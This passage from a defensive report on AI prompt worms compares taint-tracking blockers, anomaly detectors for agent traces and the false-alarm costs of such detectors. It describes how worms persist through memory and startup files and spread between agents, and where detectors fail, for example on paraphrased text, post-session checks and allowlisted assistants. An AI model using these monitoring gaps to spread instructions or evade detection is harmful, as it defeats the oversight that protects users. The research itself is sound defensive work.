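Zha and Wang's defense looks for a sequence of three events rather than a worm's wording: an agent saves something influenced by outside text, the saved material later returns to the model's input, and the agent then takes a risky action. Risky actions include sending messages to other agents, running commands, and changing files that the agent loads automatically. The software around the agent labels anything that comes from outside and anything the agent writes after reading it, and keeps these labels between sessions.

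The defense breaks the sequence at different points, depending on where the text is stored:

| Where the text is | What the defense blocks | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| Files that define the agent's identity and rules | All changes by the agent | Only an administrator can update them |
| Ordinary saved files | Loading a labeled file into the model while it can take risky actions | The agent cannot freely reread its notes about outside material |
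| Long-term memory | Free-form notes from becoming trusted memory | The agent can rely only on short, structured entries |
| New emails, web pages and messages | Risky actions after the agent has read them, unless someone approves | The agent can summarize an email but may need permission to answer it |

An ordinary program can still check or compile a labeled file, as long as it returns only limited output, such as an error code, to the model. Only a check outside the model can clear the labels, because a worm's instructions might cause the model to clear them.

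Zha and Wang also tested a simpler restriction, turning off individual permissions in one of the three agent programs, but it worked less well. An infected agent without permission to send messages kept the worm but could not pass it on. Without permission to write files, the agent could still pass the worm on but did not keep it. Turning off both permissions stopped the worm, but the agent could no longer do its job. The full defense allows each action separately and blocks only certain sequences. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce this kind of rule.

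Zha and Wang prove that, if their assumptions hold, no outside text can be saved, return later and then cause a risky action. The main assumptions are that the software monitors every relevant read and action, that it never loses a label, and that the agent starts from a clean state. Paraphrasing makes no difference, because the software labels anything the agent writes after reading outside text, whatever its wording. This is a major advantage over the Virtual Donkey, but it comes from treating harmless text the same way.

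The practical evidence is weaker than the proof. Zha and Wang tested the defense on only one of the three agent programs, where it blocked all the attacks they demonstrated. They report that the agent could still answer requests, update its memory and send messages. But they do not say how many legitimate tasks they tried or how many needed approval, and they have withheld their measurements of how much the defense slows the agent. The defense would also be hard to add to software that lets agents reach files directly, without a central program that can check each request.

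How often an owner must approve an agent's actions probably depends on the agent's job. A research assistant that reads web pages and writes summaries would rarely need approval. An email assistant reads a message from outside and then sends a reply, the sequence the defense is designed to interrupt. Its owner might have to approve nearly every reply, the kind of burden that led one OpenClaw operator to go back to an older version. Approval also weakens the guarantee, because the proof assumes that the software refuses a risky action after the agent has read outside text. If an owner approves replies out of habit, a worm's message can go out with the rest.

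## Can a detector learn what normal agent behavior looks like?

A behavior blocker's rules cover only what the person who wrote them thought of. An anomaly detector instead learns from examples of normal activity and flags whatever departs from them, so in principle it can catch a new attack. This worked in early tests in the 1990s on a mail program whose behavior hardly varied. Detectors for LLM agents have done well on some benchmarks and badly on others, with false positive rates from under 1% to 67%. The anomalies in these tests include mistakes, tampering and misleading claims, but apparently no worms.

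### Learning the habits of a mail program

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) described one of the most influential anomaly detectors. The detector monitors a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. The full series of calls may differ on every run, but the researchers found that short stretches of it hardly vary. Their detector records which calls follow which within a short window, and later looks for combinations it has not recorded.

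Suppose a healthy program makes these five calls:

`open, read, read, write, close`

With a window of three calls, the detector notes what came one and two places after each call:

| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| open | read | read |
| read | read, write | write, close |
| write | close | |

Now suppose the program makes the same five calls in another order:

`open, read, write, read, close`

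This series contains seven pairs of calls that are one or two places apart. Only two are in the table: "open" followed directly by "read", and "read" followed directly by "write". The other five are new, so the mismatch rate is 5/7, or 71%. But the detector can report only that the order is new, and a new order may be harmless. For example, a program that copies a file piece by piece alternates between reading and writing.

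Forrest and colleagues tried the method on sendmail, a mail program. They sent 112 messages of many lengths and kinds, producing more than 1.5 million system calls. Almost no new combinations appeared after about the first 3,000 calls. With a window of six calls, successful attacks had mismatch rates of 0.3% to 4.2%. The normal messages had no mismatches, but only because the researchers had added every mismatch from those messages to the list of normal combinations.

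A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in an endless loop, looked more suspicious than some of the attacks. Its mismatch rate was 1.8%, six times that of the least conspicuous attack. A threshold low enough to catch that attack would also have flagged the loop. The researchers had not yet tried the detector on a mail server in regular use, so they did not know how often it would raise false alarms there.

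Forrest and colleagues thought the method worked because a program's code stays the same and makes its system calls at fixed places. The method could still help against an AI-driven worm, because a server program may start to behave oddly when the worm exploits a flaw in it, whatever commands the worm's model writes. But they expected to miss intruders who used another person's account, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built tried stolen passwords on one machine after another. A prompt worm would be even harder to catch this way because its requests come from the victim's own assistant, which is also why a behavior blocker would struggle with it. Like anomaly detectors in general, the method is also vulnerable to attackers who imitate normal behavior.

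### Why few learned detectors left the laboratory

By 2010, researchers had published many detectors that learned what normal network traffic looked like, but few organizations used them. To explain this, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples of only normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious.

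Mistakes are also more serious in security than in many other uses of machine learning. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but an analyst has to investigate each false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Network traffic varies so much that unusual activity is common and mostly harmless. An alarm indicates only that something is unusual, so the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack.

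Sommer and Paxson also blamed how researchers tested their detectors. Organizations rarely share recordings of their network traffic, so many studies relied on simulated traffic from the late 1990s. A detector could do well on this data without being useful on a real network. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to build detectors for a narrow, well-defined kind of attack rather than for anything abnormal.

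### Agents that follow a set workflow

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) apply an idea similar to that of Forrest and colleagues to an agent's tool calls. They tested it on one agent that directs patients to hospital departments and fetches instructions for their visits, and another that files purchasing requests for a car maker.

TraceAegis learns from normal runs in two stages. It first works out the order in which the agent uses tools and divides each run into short units, such as looking up a patient's symptoms, getting a recommendation and fetching the orthopedics checklist. A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each unit occurs. It might conclude that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics.

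A new run counts as anomalous if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar one under conditions that do not fit. In the tests, some unfamiliar sequences came from users who asked the agent to search for sensitive files, and others from malicious instructions in a tool's response. The runs with familiar sequences contained deliberate mismatches, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The tests therefore included both attacks and what could be ordinary errors.

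For each agent, the researchers produced 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. These are the results when TraceAegis used the model DeepSeek-V3, with the last column calculated from the published precision and accuracy:

| Agent | Unfamiliar sequences caught | Familiar sequences with the wrong content caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 | About 3% |
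| Purchasing | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | About 7% |

The choice of model made a large difference. With Gemma-3-27B, the smallest of the five models tested, TraceAegis still caught 93% of the hospital agent's abnormal runs, but the same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 36%.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis at a technology company on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The company's testers altered 140 of the agent's runs, and TraceAegis caught 132 of them. In one attack, instructions hidden in a file made the agent write its report before it finished checking the software. The reported results do not include a false positive rate for this test.

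Each of these agents does one job in a nearly fixed order, so it resembles sendmail more than a general assistant. An assistant that plans a trip in the morning and corrects a spreadsheet in the afternoon would produce many unfamiliar sequences while doing legitimate work.

### Learning from faulty runs

Another approach is to give the detector examples of runs that went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with successful runs on 13 tasks in fields such as mathematics, programming and web browsing. They inserted a fault at a known step of each run and had a language model continue from there. The resulting collection has 63,484 runs, half of them faulty.

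The collection has three kinds of fault: the agent fails at its task, takes extra steps that don't change the result, or carries on when the task is already finished or impossible. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to recognize these faults. Its recall on new runs was 82% and its precision 83%, compared with 69% and 79% for the same model before training. It also identified the faulty step and described the fault correctly 54% of the time, while none of the untrained models reached 10%.

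None of these faults is an attack, but the extra steps resemble what a prompt worm might cause, such as an agent completing the user's task and also sending a message nobody asked for. TrajAD might flag that message, although Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested only ordinary redundancy, such as cleaning the same object twice.

TrajAD can check a run at regular intervals, stop the agent when it finds a fault and return it to the previous step. This works for a redundant calculation, but it would not undo a worm's spread if another agent had already read its message.

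### Which tools an agent calls, and what it sends them

Many agents call their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested how much information about these calls a detector needs. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool sent back, or both.

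Zavrak compared two kinds of record. The first, metadata, consisted of the name of each tool, the length of its response, and a number calculated from the arguments that does not capture their meaning. The second was the text of the arguments and responses, which Zavrak converted into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.64 with metadata, not far above guessing, while the same model reached 0.917 with content. Elsewhere, the paper also attributes the 0.64 to a second model, but every method that used content scored at least 0.89 on this data. The attacks mostly changed the tools' inputs and outputs, not which tools the agent called. For example, an agent uses the same email tool whether it sends a file to a thief or to a colleague.

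This differs from the sendmail tests, in which Forrest and colleagues caught attacks from the order of system calls while ignoring their arguments. With agents, order added little. Zavrak's first detector was a graph neural network, which can use the order of calls and how they reuse each other's results. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, did better with a summary of the embeddings that left out the order.

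| Data | Method, using content | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | Graph neural network | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| RAS-Eval | XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| ATBench | XGBoost | 0.758 | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| ATBench | Random forest | 0.784 | 61.3% | 21.1% |

The second dataset, ATBench, was much harder. It has 502 normal sessions and 497 attacks, which include prompt injections, malicious tools and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Zavrak tried four standard classifiers, which flagged 21% to 31% of the normal sessions and caught only 60% to 65% of the attacks. Zavrak attributes the weaker results to subtler attacks and to short sessions, which typically have two or three tool calls.

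A detector can look far better than it is when the same tasks appear in its training and test data. In RAS-Eval, agents performed the same 80 tasks many times, so splitting sessions at random puts the same tasks in both sets. The detector can then learn which tools go with which task instead of what an attack looks like. Zavrak found that a detector using metadata had an AUROC of 0.898 with a random split, but 0.640 when the test contained only new tasks. With content, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.891.

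The RAS-Eval results may still overstate the detector's performance. All the attacks targeted agents that used one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal sessions came from eight models. The detector may therefore have partly learned to recognize GLM-4-Flash's writing style. Zavrak found no sign that metadata revealed which model an agent used, but could not rule out that content did.

Some attacks were also much easier to catch than others. In one run, the graph neural network caught 87% of the attacks that altered both what the agent sent and what it received, but only 37% of those that altered just what it sent. The 37% figure comes from 57 sessions. Replacing one file name or identifier with another changes the text so little that the session can still pass as normal.

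These detectors learned from both normal sessions and labeled attacks. Zavrak also tried training a detector on normal sessions first and adding the labels afterward, but this gave no consistent benefit. Examples of attacks seem to have mattered more than learning normal behavior in general, and a defender facing a new kind of worm has no examples of it.

Zavrak's detector also evaluates a session only after it has ended, when a worm may already have reached the next agent. This makes it suited to audits and investigations rather than to stopping an attack. Because it evaluates each session separately, it could miss a worm that spreads only after a restart, as the one in *AgentWorm* does.

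### A detector that trusted nothing

Zavrak mentions another detector that flagged 66.7% of normal activity, a figure from Del Rosario's *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026). Zavrak lists the detector as using decision trees, but it is a language model with 8 billion parameters that Del Rosario trained further on 80,851 examples. It reads traces (step-by-step records of a run) in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

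Del Rosario tested it on 30 traces and asked it to call each one benign, suspicious or malicious.

| | Called benign | Called suspicious | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 harmless traces | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 malicious traces | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The model called 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious, which gives the 66.7%. With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. But the other results are just as bad. The model called only 60% of the malicious traces malicious, a smaller share than for the harmless ones, and if "suspicious" counts as an alarm, it flagged all 30 traces.

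Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The model seems to have learned that any series of steps is a threat. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model described this as stealing data. Del Rosario then told the model that most business activity is harmless and gave it an example of exactly this kind of report, but the results did not change.

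The same model had correctly answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions, up from 43% before the extra training, but knowing about attacks evidently did not help it recognize normal work. The 66.7% result is weak evidence of what a detector with balanced training data could achieve, although Del Rosario's target for such a version was still a false positive rate of 30% to 50%.

### Detectors that watch groups of agents

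A worm spreads between agents, so a detector that sees several of them at once may have an advantage. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns the combined work of a group of agents into a graph. Each step is a point, and links show the order of the steps, which agent delegated a task to which, and where each result went. Unlike Zavrak's detectors, Skynet learns from normal runs alone.

To do so, it makes altered copies of each normal run. Some copies preserve regularities that the researchers expect in healthy work, and others break them, for instance by having a step use a result from an unexpected source. Skynet learns to place the first kind of copy close to the original and the second kind far away. It then groups the normal runs around several centers, because agents can work normally in quite different ways. The anomaly score of a new run is its squared distance from the nearest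 center:

*S* = min over *k* of ‖*z* − *c*ₖ‖²

Here *z* is the position of the new run and each *c*ₖ is a center. As a simplified two-dimensional example, suppose the centers are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and the threshold is 4. A run at (9, 1) has a score of 1² + 1² = 2 and passes. A run at (5, 0) has a score of 25, so Skynet flags it, even though it lies at the average of the two centers.

Zhang and colleagues report that their detector, Skynet, has high recall and a false positive rate below 1% on three benchmarks. One of them is ATBench, on which Zavrak's classifiers flagged more than a fifth of normal sessions. Skynet may be a better detector, but its training runs came from a different collection, ETO. When collections are combined, a detector can learn to tell them apart by their style or format. Zavrak gives the same warning about a test that combined several sources.

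The low false positive rate also depends on how Skynet sets its threshold. Users choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 1%, and Skynet sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of the training runs exceed. About 1% of later runs will raise false alarms if they resemble the training runs, but the rate could be much higher if the agents get new tools or a new kind of work.

Skynet can score a run after every step, so it might raise an alarm before a worm's message goes out. But it needs trustworthy records from every agent involved, and a prompt worm may come from an agent that belongs to someone else.

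Other detectors try to find the compromised agent within a group. G-Safeguard, an earlier example, examines which agents communicate and what they say, then isolates those it classifies as harmful, according to *SAIGuard* (2026). It learns from labeled attacks. BlindGuard does not need labels, according to *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026). *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents XG-Guard, which looks for agents that stray from the main theme of a discussion. It also examines individual words, because a malicious instruction may take up only a small part of an otherwise normal message. That could help catch a worm hidden in a relevant reply, but XG-Guard might also flag an agent that has good reason to change the subject.

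### Agents that infect other agents

Of these studies, *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on worms. Earlier detectors for groups of agents divided them into attackers and harmless agents. *INFA-Guard* adds infected agents, which began with sound answers but adopted the attacker's position after talking to others. These agents can keep misleading others after a defender removes the original attacker. After three rounds of discussion, attacks succeeded more often when the researchers dealt with only the attackers than when they also dealt with the infected agents. The increase was 11% for attacks that planted false memories and 30% for attacks that used misleading tool results.

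INFA-Guard uses the fact that an infection has to come from somewhere. If it suspects that an agent is infected but finds nothing wrong with any agent in contact with it, it either clears the agent or looks again at its contacts. It replaces agents that it identifies as attackers and has a language model correct the replies of infected ones. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded after three rounds when the agents used GPT-4o-mini:

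| Type of attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arguments about common-sense questions | 59% | 32% | 23% |
| Misleading tool results | 68% | 13% | 2% |
| Planted memories | 38% | 18% | 6% |

These figures measure how well the defense limited the damage, but not how often it disturbed healthy agents. Tracing contacts could reduce false alarms, since an agent that behaves oddly for reasons other than infection usually has healthy contacts. But tracing works only if the defender can see the whole group. In a public channel, the infection might come from a web page or an outside agent, and INFA-Guard could wrongly clear an infected agent because all the other agents it could see were healthy.

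In these tests, a wrong answer or a harmful piece of information spreads between agents. The agents exchange replies in every round anyway, so the attacker does not have to make any of them send a message. A prompt worm must also get the agent to pass on its text. INFA-Guard is evidence that a detector can detect when one agent changes another's behavior, but not that it can detect self-replicating text.

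### What the other tests can say about worms

The tests of TraceAegis and TrajAD involve single agents, and none of the attacks that Zavrak describes has one agent pass instructions to another. These studies are still relevant to the start of an infection, because a prompt worm reaches an agent by prompt injection, and a detector that recognizes injections in general might stop it there. Using embeddings could help, because a paraphrase should have an embedding similar to the original's. This would improve on guards that look for copied words, if the similarity holds after many agents have reworded the text in turn.

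A worm could also be harder to catch than the attacks in these tests. RAS-Eval's attackers changed file names, identifiers and tool results, which made the session's content inconsistent. An agent infected by a prompt worm might write notes and messages that are consistent with the rest of its work.

In the outbreak model from *AgentWorm*, with five contacts per cycle, defenders had to find and clean about 76% of infected agents in every cycle. If the recall figures carried over to worms, XGBoost's 93% on RAS-Eval would meet that threshold, but the 60% to 65% on ATBench would not.

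### Agents with new work every day

Forrest and colleagues built a separate record of normal behavior for each program, and expected it to depend on the software version, the settings and how people used the program. An agent's behavior depends on all of these, plus the model and the task. If a company replaces its agent's model with a newer one, the agent may use different tools for the same request, even though nothing is wrong.

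Zavrak's comparison of ways to divide the data is some of the best evidence on whether what a detector learns about normal behavior carries over to new tasks. Records of which tools an agent called were useful on tasks the detector had already seen but nearly useless on new ones. Content lost much less of its value. TrajAD also worked fairly well on new tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained it without tasks in which agents act in a physical or simulated space, then tested it on those tasks. It scored 83.1% on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 83.8% for a model trained on every field. Its score for finding the faulty step and describing the fault fell further, from 53% to 38%.

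A detector can therefore learn something general about how agents behave, at least when it sees content and trains on examples of faults or attacks. Both tests were limited, though. The new tasks in RAS-Eval came from the same five areas and drew on the same 34 tools. ATBench has 2,084 tools in 999 sessions, so a detector often has to judge tools it has rarely or never seen. That may be another reason for its high false positive rates there, and a general assistant with many add-ons would pose a similar problem.

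A detector could keep learning as an agent's work changes, but it might then learn from an infected agent. If a prompt worm were already spreading when the detector collected its examples, the detector would treat the worm's messages as normal. Forrest and colleagues avoided this by generating their own messages, which is practical for a mail program but much harder for an assistant that people use in unpredictable ways.

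Some habits may stay the same while the tasks change. An assistant might handle a new subject every day but still write to the same dozen people and never edit its own startup file. Training a detector only on these habits would follow Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep its scope narrow. The detector would miss a worm that spread through regular contacts and ordinary notes, but new tasks would set it off less often.

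Defenders also have more chances to catch a worm than a single attack, because a worm has to get past a detector at every agent it infects. Forrest and colleagues made a related point about computers, that an intrusion missed at one site may be noticed at another if each site has its own record of normal behavior. If each detector independently catches a worm only 10% of the time, the chance that at least one detector raises an alarm across 20 infected agents is still 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real chance could be much lower, because detectors trained on the same data would tend to miss the same worm. Someone would also have to notice the real alarm among the detectors' false ones.

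## How many false alarms would such a detector raise?

At the error rates researchers have published, a detector watching 100,000 agent sessions a day could raise hundreds of false alarms for every attack it caught. Commercial antivirus products make far fewer mistakes in laboratory tests. But they do best on software that many people already use, and agents constantly write new scripts. Security products have begun to flag ordinary coding agents for doing things that attackers do.

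### The base-rate problem

Suppose a medical test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, the test flags 99 of the 100 sick people but also 9,999 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used this example to show why detectors with impressive test results can be of little use. People tend to forget the base rate, which here is the share of the population that has the disease.

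For a detector of hijacked agents, the base rate *b* is the share of sessions that are attacks. If *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are attacks and raise an alarm. The denominator is that share plus the share of all sessions that are harmless but raise an alarm.

Axelsson imagined a small organization whose computers logged 1,000,000 records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so *b* was 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. The formula then gives these results:

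| False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% |

Missing almost a third of the intrusions barely changes the precision, but a higher false positive rate greatly reduces it. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. He also thought that low precision would teach operators to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to check. He called his probabilities subjective, but the formula also works with other values.

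### A published detector in daily use

One of the better results for agents comes from Zavrak, whose XGBoost detector had a recall of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 7.1% on the RAS-Eval collection. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and a worm has hijacked 10 of them. Both of these numbers are invented. If the detector performed as it did in the test, an average day would look like this:

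| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 7,099 | 92,891 | 99,990 |

About one alarm in 770 would be real, a precision of 0.13%. At one minute per alarm, about 15 analysts would need eight hours to review the day's alarms.

The same error rates give a precision of about 99% on the RAS-Eval benchmark itself, because 86% of its sessions are attacks.

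For true alarms to equal false ones, *br* must equal (1 − *b*)*f*. The false positive rate would therefore have to be

*f* = *br* / (1 − *b*) = 0.0001 × 0.927 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.0093%

That is one false alarm in about 10,800 harmless sessions. Raising the alarm threshold would bring the detector closer to this rate, but Zavrak reports error rates at only one threshold, so it is unclear how many attacks the detector would still catch.

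The test was also too small to measure such a low rate. Zavrak held back about a fifth of the tasks for testing, which leaves roughly 120 harmless sessions, so a single false alarm would mean a rate of about 0.8%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0093%, a tester would need about 32,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

These estimates assume that benchmark error rates hold in daily use, which nobody has shown. Even within the benchmark, the false positive rate varied by about 3 percentage points between runs, enough to move the daily total from about 4,000 to 10,000. At the error rates the same method had on the harder ATBench collection, the company would get about 27,400 false alarms a day and catch six of the ten attacks. A detector for agents with a narrow job might do much better, but even a false positive rate of 1%, which the Skynet detector stayed below in its tests,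 would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day.

The base rate would also rise as a worm spread. If it had hijacked 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions, 12% of the alarms would be real, rising to 59% at 10,000 sessions. An alarm would be least likely to be real at the start of an outbreak, when a quick response would help most.

False positive rates are hard to compare unless they use the same unit, such as a tool call or a session. If a detector checks each tool call separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, a session with 50 calls has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

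### How often security products are wrong

Independent laboratories regularly test whether security products flag harmless files. The German laboratory AV-TEST tested 16 business products by copying nearly 1.5 million harmless files onto computers, installing dozens of applications and opening 500 websites (Selinger, 2026). Several products wrongly flagged a single file, and there were no other false alarms. SE Labs (2026) found that false alarms were not a problem for any of the business products it tested.

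One file in 1.5 million is 0.00007%, far below the 0.0093% in the worked example. But that rate is for files rather than sessions. A product can judge many files by comparing them with known ones, which is easier than judging what a program or an agent does.

Other tests found larger differences between products. In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), 20 consumer products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms, with an average of 14. The laboratory does not state how many harmless files it used, so we cannot convert these counts into rates. More false alarms did not guarantee better protection. The product with 54 stopped 99.17% of the malware, while the product with two stopped 99.97%.

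In AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), none of the 16 products raised a false alarm on common business programs, but three each raised between 31 and 65 on uncommon or non-business software. AV-Comparatives suggests that organizations that write their own software consider the second result. It may matter even more for companies with coding agents, since a script an agent has just written is new to every security product.

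The closest of these tests to behavioral detection concerns endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record activity on each computer and alert analysts to anything suspicious. For AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), testers carried out an attack in 14 steps and, separately, five harmless administrative tasks. Two of the products show opposite compromises:

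| Product | Attack steps that raised an alert | Harmless tasks that raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender GravityZone | 11 of 14 | 1 of 5 |
| ManageEngine Endpoint Central | 5 of 14 | 0 of 5 |

Bitdefender's product raised a false alarm on one harmless task, a script that checked a computer's internet connection. ManageEngine's product had fewer false alarms, but an analyst would have had to search its records to find most of the attack. According to AV-Comparatives, those records covered 13 of the 14 steps.

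Five harmless tasks are too few to estimate a false positive rate, and the published results probably make the industry look better than it is. A product can pass with alerts on up to three of the five tasks, and AV-Comparatives publishes results only for the nine products that passed.

### False alarms that disabled healthy computers

A false alarm does more harm when the product acts on it automatically. According to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), a single false alarm can cause data loss or make a system unavailable.

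In April 2010, a signature update caused McAfee's antivirus software to flag svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. Many Windows XP computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. In January 2023, Microsoft updated a behavior rule in Defender meant to stop Office macros from misusing Windows functions. The new version deleted program shortcuts from the Start menu and taskbar. The programs still worked, but people could no longer open them in the usual way.

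Each mistake affected many computers because they all received the same update. A company whose employees use the same assistant would run a similar risk, since one faulty rule could stop every copy at once. Even without such a failure, the detector in the worked example would interrupt one harmless session in 14 if it blocked everything it flagged. Someone whose agent runs 20 sessions a day would have one or two interrupted.

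### The alarms analysts already receive

Large organizations often have a security operations center, where analysts check the alarms from many products. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), analysts attributed many false alarms to legitimate activity that did match a rule, which the study calls "benign triggers". The 99% in the title reflects analysts' impressions and is not a measured rate.

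Yang, Iyer and Wang later counted the alerts at a center that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. Its network monitor produced 115 million alerts over four years, or about 79,000 a day. In the same period there were 11 known successful attacks, about one for every 10 million alerts. Many of the other alerts may have concerned real attacks that failed, so this ratio is not a false positive rate. But it does show that a single alert may be weak evidence of a break-in.

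Yang (2024) also reports that a single confirmed attack usually needed more than one analyst, and that the investigation afterward took 53 days on average. By this center's standards, 7,100 alarms a day would not be many for software to produce, but analysts could not investigate each one carefully.

### When ordinary agents look like attackers

Agents are likely to cause many false alarms, because much of their legitimate work involves running scripts and contacting websites, as did the connection check that triggered Bitdefender's product. They also write code, use stored passwords, start new programs and send messages to other agents.

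Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) gives some of the first measurements. The security company examined a week of alerts from June 2026 about activity that coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex had started on Windows computers. Counted by number of machines, 56% of the cases where a rule blocked activity involved access to passwords or other credentials, and 29% involved running suspicious commands or programs.

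| What the agent did | What it resembled | What Sophos concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypted saved browser data in order to control a browser | Password theft | Almost certainly harmless |
| Tried to download the Python programming language, and switched to another Windows tool when a rule blocked the first | An intruder looking for a way around a defense | The download was legitimate |
| Wrote a script into the folder of programs that run at startup | Malware preparing to survive a restart | Purpose unclear |
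| Wrote commands with an unusual kind of text formatting | Malicious commands in disguise | The rule needed narrowing |

The download is the most relevant to AI-driven worms. Sophos notes that changing tactics after a failure used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script, and that harmless agents now do it routinely. On a network with many coding agents, repeated failures like those of Guan and colleagues' worm would therefore be weaker evidence of an attack.

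These figures do not give a false positive rate, because Sophos does not report how many machines ran agents without setting off any rule. They also cover only one week and one company's customers, and Sophos writes that the change in what its rules catch is "not large yet". There do not seem to be comparable figures for agents that message one another, which would be more relevant to prompt worms.

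Whether such alerts count as false alarms depends partly on what a company allows. Sophos narrowed the old formatting rule but argues for keeping other rules unchanged, because decrypting passwords is risky no matter who does it. The same alert can therefore be useful to someone who sets limits for agents but a false alarm for someone looking for a worm.

Sometimes even an expert cannot tell whether an alarm is false. Elastic (2026), another security company, describes a case from July 2026 in which programs started by Claude Code on a programmer's Mac made a service reachable from the internet, logged in to it with a password, and installed a startup item that kept the connection open. Elastic found that the agent may have been helping its user manage a private dashboard from elsewhere, or that something more serious may have been going on. The evidence fit both explanations, and Elastic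 did not choose between them.

### What it costs to have fewer false alarms

The simplest remedy is an allowlist, which names programs or actions that a detector treats as safe. AV-Comparatives notes that some products may raise more false alarms offline, when they cannot check their maker's online list. But an allowlist also protects anything that can act through a listed program. If a company exempted its own assistant, it would stop most false alarms about the assistant but would also exempt a prompt worm that spreads through it. Elastic therefore advises analysts not to dismiss serious alerts just because a trusted coding agent was involved.

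A defender can also wait for several related alarms before investigating. Suppose analysts act only when the detector from the worked example flags two linked sessions, such as an agent's session and that of another agent it has just messaged. If the detector's mistakes were independent, it would flag both sessions 0.5% of the time when both were harmless (0.071²) and 86% of the time when both were hijacked (0.927²). In practice, the mistakes might not be independent, because two agents working on the same unusual project could trigger false alarms for the same reason. The defender would also have to let the worm reach a second agent before responding.

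Combining alarms can also create new mistakes. In the EDR test, Bitdefender's product linked several of its own minor alerts about the connection check and reported a routine script as a suspected network breach. Elastic recommends grouping alerts by session so analysts can see what happened before and after each one. Grouping makes a case easier to understand but does not make the individual alerts more accurate.

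Another option is to delay either the response or the suspicious action. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes sometimes waiting before acting on an alarm, since acting on every one is expensive when most are false. Legitimate work can continue during the wait, but a worm can also keep spreading. A defender can instead hold back the suspicious action, as Williamson's throttle does with new connections. This contains the worm, but users may have to wait for an assistant's reply until someone can read it. In a 2025 test, AV-Comparatives counted delays to people's work as part of a security product's cost.

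Human reviewers can correct a detector's mistakes only if they have enough time and information to decide each case. More time might not have settled the case on the programmer's Mac. Elastic's analysts had several days of records from the computer, but these lacked the full command that opened the connection, and the published account does not include the user's instructions to Claude Code.

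## What would agents and their hosts have to record?

To trace a worm from one agent to the next, a defender needs to know what each agent read, saved and did, and which agents it wrote to. By default, the main open standard for logging AI agents leaves out most of the text that agents read and write. Researchers have built tools that recover some of the missing links on a single computer and add less than 10% to the time a task takes. Following a message from one organization to another is much harder because each usually has records of only its own agents.

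### Following one message

Suppose Ana and Ben work for different companies and both use AI assistants. On Monday, Ana's assistant reads a message in a channel the companies share: "The picnic has moved to Thursday. Please tell anyone bringing food." The assistant saves a note. On Tuesday, a new session of the assistant loads the note and writes to Ben's assistant, "Food for the picnic is now needed on Thursday." Ben's assistant then moves "Buy salad" in his calendar to Wednesday.

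Nothing is wrong here, but a prompt worm could spread through the same steps. To link the calendar change to the original message, an investigator would need these records:

| What happened | What the record has to include |
|---|---|
| Ana's assistant read the original message | An identifier for the message, and the session that read it |
| It saved a note | The file, its new contents, and the session that wrote it |
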